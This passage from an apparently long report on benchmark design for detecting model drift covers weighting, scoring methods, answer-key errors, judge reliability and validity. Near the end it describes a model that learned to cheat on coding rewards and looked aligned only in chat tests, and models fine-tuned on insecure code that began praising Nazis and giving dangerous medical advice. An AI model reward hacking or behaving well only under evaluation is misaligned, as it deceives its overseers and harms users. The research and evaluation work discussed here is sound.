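*K-Bench* (2026), by contrast, describes a suite that keeps scientists' requests to an agent as they came and leaves all the scoring to judges. This preserves the mix of requests, but the scores depend on the judges' reliability. Some suites keep neither the mix nor a simple scoring rule. According to *K-Bench*, WildBench's builders picked 1,024 real users' tasks from over a million chat logs because they were challenging, so the easy requests are missing.

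Privacy and safety filters also remove some conversations. *UXBench* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 interactions between a Chinese assistant and users who had opted in, and its pipeline deletes sexual, violent and otherwise harmful conversations. This is understandable, but the suite therefore can't show whether a model has become more willing to answer harmful requests.

### Building a suite from paid work

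Another approach is to start from jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built *GDPval* to test models on work that people are paid to do. They took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP and, within each, chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o labelled at least 60% of its O*NET tasks as digital, with tasks weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This left 44 occupations.

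Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a legal brief. The full set has 1,320 tasks, at least 30 per occupation, and tasks went through an average of five human reviews. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the model's product with the human's without being told which was which, and a single comparison took over an hour.

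Frequency plays a small part in how GDPval selects tasks. It helps determine which occupations count as digital, but sectors and occupations are chosen for their economic value, and each occupation gets about 30 tasks regardless of how many people work in it. Patwardhan and colleagues also exclude work that needs personal data, proprietary software or conversation with other people, and they give the model all the context at the start. GDPval is therefore informative about valuable, self-contained office work, but it has little bearing on the 73% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 that were unrelated to work.

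Another alternative to frequency, besides dollar value, is expert preference. *JobBench* (2026) selects the workflows that experts most want to hand over to an AI system, which may not be the most common or the best paid.

### The argument for weighting by frequency

Suppose requests fall into categories, that category k makes up a share w_k of them, and that the model handles a share a_k of that category correctly. The weighted score is

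$$S = \sum_k w_k a_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Lv and colleagues define a score of this form, though their main leaderboard uses the plain average over items. The argument for S has four premises:

1. The tester wants to know how often the model handles a request correctly.
2. The shares w_k match the requests of the users in question.
3. The items in each category are typical of that category, so the measured a_k is close to the true one.
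4. Every request matters equally.

If the premises hold, S is the probability that the model gets a randomly chosen request right, and any other weights would give a worse estimate. This follows by arithmetic, so anyone who disagrees must reject a premise.

The filtering in RealClawBench is a reason to doubt the third. The second is fragile because there is no single population of users. In the earlier example of a model that gets 90% of coding requests right and 60% of everything else, S is 61.3% if coding makes up 4.2% of requests, as it does for ChatGPT, and 69.9% if it makes up 33%.

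This matters for detecting drift, because a tester who updates the weights between two runs will mix changes in demand with changes in the model. Writing the later values with a prime, the change in S splits exactly into two parts:

$$S' - S = \sum_k w_k\,(a'_k - a_k) + \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,a'_k$$

Only the first sum reflects the model. Keeping the task weights fixed makes the second sum zero. The tester can still publish a score with updated weights to describe current use.

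People learn what a model is bad at and stop asking for it, so a suite weighted by current use will give little weight to the model's weaknesses. In Anthropic's survey, many respondents named judgment and management as things AI lacks, and Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude mainly for other tasks. A suite weighted by use will also be slow to show an improvement that would change what people ask for.

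### Rare categories and rare failures

Now suppose that a category with 0.1% of use goes badly wrong and accuracy in it falls from 95% to 50%. If nothing else changes,

$$\Delta S = 0.001 \times (50 - 95) = -0.045 \text{ percentage points}$$

This fall of 0.045 points would be too small to detect in the total score of any practical suite. With 1,000 independent items and a score near 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 points, nearly 30 times the size of the fall. Reducing the standard error to the size of the fall would take about 790,000 items. A suite of 1,000 items chosen in proportion to use would also contain only one item from this category.

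Yet the failure could affect many people. ChatGPT's consumer users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at that volume a fall of this kind would produce roughly 1.2 million extra bad answers a day.

Testers can solve this problem by setting the number of items in a category separately from its weight. They can include 30 items from the rare category and still multiply the category's accuracy by 0.001 when calculating S. The expected number of correct answers among those 30 would fall from 28 or 29 to 15, which is hard to miss if someone checks the category's own score. The guaranteed minimum for rare categories in RealClawBench serves this purpose.

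Some failures are rare even within their category. If a failure occurs on a share p of requests, the chance of seeing none in n independent items is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 requests therefore takes about 3,000 items to detect, and one that occurs once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If a model passes all n items, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A perfect score on RealClawBench, which has 281 tasks, would show with the same confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.1%.

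A tester can find a rare failure with far fewer items by sampling from the category where it occurs. Suppose the model fails on 1% of requests in a category that makes up 0.1% of use. One request in 100,000 then produces the failure, so a tester would need about 300,000 items from general traffic to be fairly sure of seeing it, but only about 300 from within the category. The tester has to suspect the category already, so random traffic is still useful for finding failures nobody thought of. Seeing a failure once also doesn't show that it is new, since the earlier version may have had it at the same rate.

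### Weighting by harm

The fourth premise, that every request matters equally, is the hardest to defend. S counts a clumsy birthday poem and a wrong drug dose as one failure each. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) makes a similar criticism of benchmarks in general, that evaluators rarely measure how large a model's errors are or how prone it is to catastrophic ones. The paper suggests this is one reason models with high scores disappoint in industry.

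One way to include severity is to give each category a number h_k for the harm that a typical failure does, and calculate the expected harm per request:

$$H = \sum_k w_k\,(1 - a_k)\,h_k$$

Frequency is still in the formula, but a rare category can now dominate. Take the same fall from 95% to 50% in a category with 0.1% of use. Let the model get 80% of all other requests right, and count an ordinary failure as one unit of harm. The result depends almost entirely on how much worse a failure in the rare category is:

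| Harm of a failure in the rare category | Expected harm before | Expected harm after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.1999 | 0.2003 | 0.2% |
| 10 units | 0.2003 | 0.2048 | 2% |
| 100 units | 0.2048 | 0.2498 | 22% |
| 1,000 units | 0.2498 | 0.6998 | 180% |

The table supports arguments both for and against weighting by harm. If some failures are 1,000 times as bad as others, a score that ignores this will miss most of what matters. But nobody can measure whether a wrong answer about medicines is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a dull poem, so two careful testers could look at the same replies and disagree about whether an update was a minor nuisance or a disaster. Frequency is easier to establish, because a provider can count how often people ask about medicines. Frequency weights also protect against a suite made up entirely of alarming cases, on which a model could do well while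 getting worse at the editing and explaining that most people use it for.

For malicious requests, past frequency is a poor guide to future frequency. If a model starts giving usable instructions for an attack, people who want them will find out and ask more often, and some need only one such answer. It therefore makes more sense to test how the model responds when someone tries hard to get a harmful answer than to weight the result by how often people have tried so far.

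For most purposes, combining frequency and harm into a single number isn't worth the argument over h. A tester can instead publish S for ordinary use, along with a separate failure rate for each category where a mistake would be serious. Each of these categories should have enough items, by the 3/p rule, to rule out an unacceptable failure rate.

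## Choosing tasks with objectively checkable answers

Objective tasks are not always easy to evaluate, although Chen and colleagues assumed in their 2023 comparison that they are. An item is objective to the extent that competent scorers, working separately under the same instructions, would give the same reply the same score. A single reply can therefore raise both objective and subjective questions. For example, scorers will agree on whether a eulogy is under 300 words but disagree about whether it is moving.

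Objectivity is separate from ease of grading. Experts may need days to check a long mathematical proof, yet they usually end up agreeing on whether it is valid. Anyone can mark a poem out of ten in a minute, but the marks will vary. Objectivity is also separate from relevance, since a question can be objective even if hardly anyone asks it.

Scorers can also agree while the answer key is wrong or too narrow. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that either certifies a model's answer or declines to. On 185 questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, two model graders agreed on 184. About 9 of the 105 certified answers were wrong by the key, but all 105 were defensible after allowing for differences of convention, interpretation or answer extraction. The graders applied the key in the same way, but their agreement didn't show that the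 key held the only right answers.

Some agreement is luck. Two scorers who each pass 90% of replies at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the scorers actually agree, and p_e is the share on which luck alone would make them agree. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the two random scorers.

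### What each scoring method records

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, 17% used model judges and 13% used human ratings.

Exact match compares a reply, or a part that software extracts from it, with a stored answer. It ignores near misses and the working behind the answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but may reject "4.00". If an update made a model add decimal places, the model would seem to have got worse at arithmetic. Bean and colleagues recommend checking the extraction software separately and measuring the effect of any required format.

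Scorers can hardly disagree about which letter a model picked on a multiple-choice question, but the letter doesn't show whether the model knew the answer or guessed. If a model knows a share k of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4, so when k falls by 10 points, the score falls by only 7.5. Software also has to find the letter in the reply. In an audit, *The Metanym Game* (2026) rescored twelve models' replies to GPQA Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, and counted only explicit final statements of the answer. Nine models' scores stayed the same, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 80.81% to 77.27% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 63.13% to 60.10%. An update that changed only how a model ends its replies could therefore lower its score by about three points.

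Running code against tests shows whether a program gives the expected outputs, but not whether the code is readable or has bugs that the tests don't trigger. Formatting around the code can also make a correct program fail, as in the 2023 comparison, so it is worth recording scores with and without the formatting.

Counting refusals reduces each reply to "declined" or "answered". Scorers usually agree on which label applies. Kaplan's automatic labels, for example, matched the reviewers' on 71 of 72 replies. But the count doesn't record partial help, such as a reply that explains the chemistry but omits the dangerous step, or show whether a refusal was appropriate. If refusals fall, the model may have become more dangerous or may have stopped turning down harmless questions, so a suite needs both harmful and harmless requests. If software counts refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm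 sorry", a model that keeps refusing but stops apologising will appear to have become compliant.

People can rate qualities that no program can check, though a single number doesn't record the rater's reasons. How much raters agree depends on the task. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, report a kappa of 0.920 between human annotators on one set of paired replies, after removing ties, but only 0.562 on a set of technical answers graded at three levels. Raters may also reward a change in layout, such as added headings or bullet points, as if it were a change in substance.

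A model judge can apply the same kinds of instructions as a human rater at far lower cost. It records a label or a mark, which an answer's layout can influence, as it can with a human rater. Some errors in a score also come from the questions themselves.

### Errors in the answer key

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, set out to build "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score is possible. They took questions from fifteen popular benchmarks, gave them to several leading models, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise broken, and if only the answer key was wrong, they corrected it.

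| Type of benchmark | Questions | Removed as badly written | Key corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (6) | 1,312 | 76 | 7 |
| Logic (3) | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| Reading tables (1) | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| Reading comprehension (3) | 750 | 193 | 16 |
| Common sense (1) | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| Questions about images (1) | 600 | 352 | not comparable |

Across the fourteen text benchmarks, about 10% of the questions were bad, while fewer than 1% had a wrong answer key that could be corrected. Of these benchmarks, reading comprehension did worst, largely because its questions were too open-ended for anyone to list every acceptable answer. These counts are minimums because the method misses a bad question if every model gives the key's answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* reports more invalid questions in two of the same benchmarks.

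In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for errors in seven benchmarks. Stronger models should match a correct answer key more often than weaker ones, so a key they match less often is suspect. In one suspect item, the answer marked correct was that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. The method flagged 874 of about 19,000 items, and 81% of those turned out to be mislabelled or subjective. Some errors had passed unchanged from older benchmarks into newer ones. However, GPT-5.4 decided which items counted as mislabelled, using the judgments of several strong models, so a mistake that strong models share could look like an error in the key.

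Automatic checks also miss many flawed questions. Experts had marked 9 of 373 MMLU questions as flawed, and the signals tested in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) caught two to four of the nine.

Faulty answer keys distort a model's measured accuracy more than its ranking against other models. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 medical questions, most of them chosen because leading models disagreed on them or all twelve models failed them. It flagged 125 in the end. Removing these raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points, but only two closely matched models swapped ranks.

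The same reasoning applies to two versions of one model. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, those items can't shift the measured change in score by more than 3 points, but they can shift it in the wrong direction, because a model that learns the right answer to one of them loses a mark. This matters most when scores are near the maximum. On most of the benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues examined, label errors accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

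### How reliable model judges are

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges across about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people indicated which of two replies they preferred, kappa between judge and human ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench, where one reply is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.875, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Objective items therefore have an advantage even when a model does the scoring, provided the model is strong.

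Norman and colleagues warn that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. Chance can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement with three equally common labels would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their 85% figure leaves out pairs that the human called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

A judge can be very consistent and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B nearly always repeated its own verdicts, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but its rate of choosing the reply in one position was 19 percentage points away from 50%, even though it was shown every pair in both orders. Position also affects stronger judges. Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on an adversarial test when they swapped the two replies. Averaging verdicts over both orders removes most of this bias,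 but asking the same judge several times doesn't, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. The accuracy of the smallest judge they tested rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

The evidence on whether judges favour longer replies is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the replies; it was below 0.011 for every judge. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to replies and measured a verbosity bias of roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax judges, one of which was also in the first study. The padding experiment is more informative for detecting drift, because a model update might also change the length of replies without changing their substance.

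### Does a judge's bias cancel out?

The algebra supports only a limited form of Kaplan's argument that a judge's constant biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison. Let θ be the true share of good replies. The judge accepts a good reply with probability q₁ (its sensitivity) and rejects a bad one with probability q₀ (its specificity). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected share of replies that the judge accepts:

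$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

If q₀ and q₁ stay constant, the last term disappears when the tester subtracts the earlier score from the later one, marked with a prime:

$$p' - p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)(\theta' - \theta)$$

If a model hasn't changed, the expected difference in its scores is zero, however biased the judge is. But the judge's errors make a real change look smaller. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a 10-point fall in quality appears as a 6-point fall. If the two rates add up to 1, the judge is no better than chance, and a real change has no effect on the expected scores.

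The crucial premise is that q₀ and q₁ stay constant, and using the same judge doesn't guarantee this. Both rates are averages over the kinds of reply that the model produces, so they can change when the replies do. Writing J for q₀ + q₁ − 1, the full difference is

$$p' - p = J(\theta' - \theta) + \theta'(q_1' - q_1) - (1 - \theta')(q_0' - q_0)$$

When a model update produces more harmful answers, a fall in the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful answers it catches) can offset the rise and leave the measured rate unchanged. Kaplan's classifier for medical advice caught only 77% of answers known to be harmful. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are harmful and the classifier flags 7.7% of all answers. An update then makes another 10% harmful, all of a kind that the classifier misses. The harmful share has doubled, but the classifier still flags 7.7% because its sensitivity has halved,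 even though the classifier itself has not changed.

Kaplan accepts that changes within a blind spot will escape detection, but says that the null test demonstrates the cancellation directly. The test does so only for a model that hasn't changed. Both samples contain the same mix of replies, so the test can't show whether the error rates would stay the same after an update.

A change in style can produce the opposite error, a false alarm. Suppose 80% of replies are correct both before and after an update, but the new replies sound more confident and the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5. If sensitivity stays at 0.9, the measured score rises from 78% to 82% even though the model is no more accurate.

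Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a large error of this general kind when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but one judge put it 12.7 points lower and a second put it 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. On mathematics, where the models were almost level, the first judge put Gemma 4.6 points behind. These models come from different developers, and two versions of one model may differ less. Still, the result shows that a judge's errors are not always the same for two sets of replies. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports experiments in which confidence intervals built from raw judge scores nearly always contained the true value for some combinations of judge and model,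 and never did for others.

Evaluators can correct the scores with human labels, but the labels should cover replies from both versions. When Fiedler estimated the first judge's error rates once and applied them to both models, the biology result got worse, with a 33-point difference in the wrong direction. A method that used human labels for each model's replies got the direction right but put the difference at 14.9 points, about three times its true size. An easier check is to take old replies, change only their length or layout, and see whether the judge's scores move.

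### When the judge is updated

The judge itself may also change between two runs of a suite. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same research proposals to old and new versions of three open judges. They found three kinds of change, each with a different remedy:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. A tester can largely correct an average shift like this by comparing the two judges on a small common set.
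- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, and more lenient on the strongest third, by 0.43. The average barely moved. No adjustment to the average can repair this, so the tester has to score the old replies again or keep the old judge.
- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, while still writing specific comments on each. A judge that has stopped distinguishing good from bad is useless for this task, although the same version still worked on code reviews.

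Newer judges are not always harsher, although GPT-5.5 was harsher than GPT-5.4, by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 test proposals and 0.73 on the larger pool. The small set correctly showed the direction of the change but underestimated its size. Zhang and Yang suggest spending about 200 calls on such a set before trusting a new judge, and checking whether scores have bunched together before looking at the average.

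*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies a similar idea to continuous monitoring. The tester keeps a fixed set of human-scored replies, called anchors, and has the current judge score some of them at regular intervals. Because the anchors are fixed, if the judge's scores move away from the human scores, the judge must have changed. Li's method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge in all 60 runs. It also correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs after a switch to a stricter scoring prompt.

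Anchors protect against changes in the judge, but an unchanged judge can still misjudge new replies. If an update gives the tested model a more confident style, the judge may score its replies higher for that style alone, and the old anchors won't show this. To detect it, the tester has to add human scores for some of the new replies.

### Flattery, tone, length and advice

A suite with only objectively checkable tasks would leave out much of what people care about in a chatbot. Writing is one of the most common uses of ChatGPT, and exact-match scoring can't measure whether an edited letter reads well. Adding more algebra questions also won't help detect that a model has started flattering its users.

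Often the tester can replace a vague question with a narrower one on which scorers will agree. Kaplan's preliminary battery did this for flattery by testing whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user objects. The other questions in this table follow the same approach:

| Quality | Narrower question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Does the model keep a correct answer when the user objects? | Praise for a weak poem or a reckless plan |
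| Tone | Does the reply apologise or use exclamation marks? | Warmth, sarcasm, condescension |
| Excessive length | How many words does the reply have? | Whether the extra words were useful |
| Advice on chest pain | Does the reply tell the user when to call an ambulance? | Whether the advice suits this person |

Questions with objectively checkable answers are better for detecting change than for judging quality. A word count can show that replies have doubled in length, and scorers will agree on the count. Whether the replies are now too long depends on the request. A reply of 600 words may be too long for a recipe but too short for a contract. Some requests for advice have clearly wrong answers even though scorers would never agree on the best one, so it is still useful to check the replies for dangerous omissions.

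A scoring rubric made up of several narrow questions can recover much of the agreement between scorers. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four model judges scored 250 free-form replies under identical instructions. Their agreement was 0.867 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles several scorers, where 0.80 is the usual threshold for good agreement. However, models can share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of objectivity than agreement among people who score separately. For the human check, four people rated how appropriate one judge's scores were. This is easier to pass than blind scoring because the raters start from the judge's answer.

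A rubric also shifts some of the subjectivity to its author, who decides what counts and how much. Land and Bikel found benchmark items where the reply labelled better met a surface requirement, while the rejected reply did more of what the user wanted. An update could similarly raise a model's score by teaching it to satisfy the rubric's wording without serving the user better. For qualities like these, a tester can keep a small set of items on which people compare old and new replies without knowing which is which, and report which version the raters prefer and how often they agree.

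## Whether scores on a narrow suite support claims about overall behaviour

Suppose a model answers 92% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, and its developer announces that it is good at mathematical reasoning and will be a reliable help with household accounts. Getting from the score to that claim takes three inferences:

1. **From these items to all items of the kind.** The model would do about as well on other school problems. This needs content validity, which means that the items cover the important parts of what the suite is supposed to test.
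2. **From items of that kind to an ability or disposition.** The model solves such problems because it can reason mathematically. This needs construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure.
3. **From the ability to behaviour in use.** The model will reason well when someone brings it real accounts. This needs external validity. Bean and colleagues divide it into ecological validity, a test's relevance to real settings, and predictive validity, its success in forecasting later performance.

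Many writers, Bean and colleagues among them, also use "construct validity" as a name for the whole chain.

Each inference can fail while the others hold. Using AIME scores to predict how a model handles larger numbers would be a failure of content validity, because AIME is a mathematics competition that students take without calculators, and its numbers keep the arithmetic easy. Using GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems, to measure reasoning can be a failure of construct validity, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A model that reasons soundly but makes a multiplication error gets the same zero as one that can't reason at all.

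As an example of a failure in use, Kaplan cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned during training to cheat to earn rewards on coding tasks. The model became misaligned, meaning it behaved in harmful or deceptive ways its developers didn't want. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent.

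Small losses at each inference add up. If the score correlates at 0.8 with performance on all items of the kind, that performance at 0.8 with the ability, and the ability at 0.8 with behaviour in use, the score correlates at only 0.8³, or about 0.51, with behaviour in use. (This assumes that the errors at each inference are unrelated.)

A tester who only wants to know whether a model has changed does not need any of the three inferences. A large shift on fixed items under fixed settings is enough to show a change, as it was in the 2023 ChatGPT comparison. The inferences become necessary when the tester claims that the model has got worse at mathematics, or that an unchanged score means the rest of its behaviour is unchanged.

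### How often benchmark builders check

Bean and colleagues reviewed how benchmark builders support these inferences. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522. Then 29 experts reviewed the remaining papers by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. An expert answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made in the paper.

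| Inference | What the builders did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|---|
| To all items of the kind | Drew at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| | Used only datasets that were easy to get | 12.3% |
| To an ability or disposition | Defined the quality they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| | Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| | Compared it with benchmarks of similar qualities | 35.2% |
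| To behaviour in use | Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| | Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| All comparisons of scores | Used error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness, on which researchers don't agree.

These percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement after correcting for chance averaged only 0.524. The 53.4% is also generous, because a paper could count towards it by arguing that its design captured users' intentions better, even if no one had checked. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

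Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define the quality they want to measure, measure only that quality, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for questions leaking into training data, use statistics to compare models, analyse the models' errors, and justify their claim about what the benchmark measures.

The recommendations are about describing models, and guarding against leaked questions can make change harder to detect. Bean and colleagues mention benchmarks that keep replacing their questions. When the score on such a benchmark moves, a tester can't easily tell whether the model or the questions changed.

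### Estimating construct validity from the scores

The scores themselves can provide some evidence about construct validity. Two tests of mathematical ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with a history quiz (discriminant validity). If a mathematics test correlates as highly with the history quiz as it does with the other mathematics test, the scores don't distinguish mathematical ability from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

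Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, turns this idea into a statistical model. It begins with factor analysis, which psychologists use to study human abilities:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here x lists one model's scores on all the tests, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, L records how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e is error particular to each test. Earlier researchers who applied this to language models found a dominant ability behind nearly all the scores. Kearns suspected that it was just the models' size in disguise, and so made the abilities depend on the number of parameters, n:

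$$f = w \log n + \varepsilon$$

The numbers in w measure how much each ability grows with model size. Kearns also transformed the scores, because accuracy tends to rise in an S-shaped curve from the level of guessing towards 100% as models grow.

Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from parsing logical formulas to spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, but fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict. In the plain factor analysis, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

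Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by size, but a result in the thesis makes this doubtful. An analysis that used the transformed scores but left out the size variable gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The transformation, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the general factor.

Kearns also left out each task in turn and tried to predict the top fifth of scores on it from the other 18 tasks. The average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for a method based on principal components and 3.561 for size alone. But the advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task, on sequences of events. So the thesis provides a reasonable way to look for distinct abilities, but not good evidence that the new model finds them better than the old ones.

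Kearns acknowledges that the tasks are contrived and don't assess safety. Many of the models in the data may be near-copies of one another. An earlier study kept only 591 of 3,862 models from the same leaderboard, partly to remove redundant ones.

### The best case for a narrow suite

If scores on most tests rise and fall together from model to model, distinct abilities are hard to find, but a tester can run a few of the tests and predict scores on the others.

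Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible scores existed. To fill the gaps, they put percentage scores on a scale that stretches out the two ends, standardised each benchmark, and predicted the score of model m on benchmark b as

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \mu + a_m + c_b + u_m \cdot v_b$$

The first three terms are an overall average, an adjustment for the model and an adjustment for the benchmark. The last term multiplies each of two numbers that describe the model by the matching number for the benchmark, then adds the products. Using more than two numbers for each made the predictions worse.

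The main pattern in the completed table was general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks tended to rise with it. A weaker pattern separated coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web search by agents.

Given a model's scores on five benchmarks, the method predicted its published results with a median error of 3.93 points. This figure is optimistic, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same table of scores they tested on, and counted the five known scores as predictions with no error. In a harder test on 27 models, they trained the method only on models released earlier and gave it five randomly chosen scores for each new model. The median error was 4.83 points, which again counts the known scores as having no error. Some of the error probably comes from developers running the same benchmark under different settings, so a tester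 who keeps settings consistent might get more accurate predictions.

Testers can also shorten a single benchmark. One common approach uses item response theory, which treats the chance of a correct answer to item i as a function of the model's ability θ:

$$p_i(\theta) = c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}$$

Here β is the item's difficulty, α is how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger models, and c is the chance of guessing right. After estimating these from many models' answers, a tester can estimate a new model's ability, θ, from a few informative items. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe one such method, MetaBench, which keeps 3% of the items in six benchmarks and still supports the same overall conclusions.

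Collecting the reference answers takes the most resources. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) claims that all earlier methods for shortening benchmarks need many models' results on the same set of questions, though Zeng and Papailiopoulos name an exception.

These results are a good reason to use narrow suites for rough estimates of a new model's capability. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the predictions ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time.

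### Why the same items may not track change within one model

Two benchmarks can rank models almost identically and still respond differently when a developer updates one of those models. Similarly, taller people are heavier on average, but an adult who gains weight doesn't grow taller.

Suppose a model's scores on two tests are both the sum of its general ability and something specific to each test. Let the general part have a standard deviation of σ_g across models and the specific parts a standard deviation of σ_s each. The correlation between the tests is then

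$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across models and each test's specific part has one of 5, scores on the two tests correlate at 0.94. The same formula works for updates to one model, but with the standard deviations of the changes. If a typical update shifts general ability by 1 point and each specific part by 3, the changes correlate at only 0.10. A tester who ran one test would then learn almost nothing about the change on the other, even though the two tests rank models in almost the same order.

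The numbers are invented, but the assumption behind them is plausible. The models in these tables vary greatly in size and span several years of progress, while an update often changes how a model responds without changing its size. The 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions provides a real example, in which accuracy on prime numbers fell sharply while the score on multi-step factual questions rose.

Item response theory has the same weakness. It treats every item as a measure of one ability, θ, so a shortened test can detect an update that changes that ability. But if an update makes the model refuse a certain kind of question, and the shortened test includes no questions of that kind, the estimate of θ won't change.

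The tables also consist mostly of capability tests. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's analysis, a safety benchmark was among the five benchmarks with the weakest link to general capability. To find out whether a few items can track changes in behaviour, researchers need to change models and then measure their behaviour broadly, as they have in work on emergent misalignment.

### Emergent misalignment and its replications

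Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on coding requests. In every training example, the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

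The experiment had two controls. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. In the original tests, models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes didn't either, so the insecure code alone didn't seem to be responsible. A model judge scored the replies, and a coherent reply counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 out of 100.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on 48 others. Betley and colleagues had registered the 48 in advance, but picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. The eight are a reasonable choice for detecting the effect, but 20% is not a good estimate of the model's general rate of misalignment. Many later studies nonetheless used the eight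 questions as their standard test.

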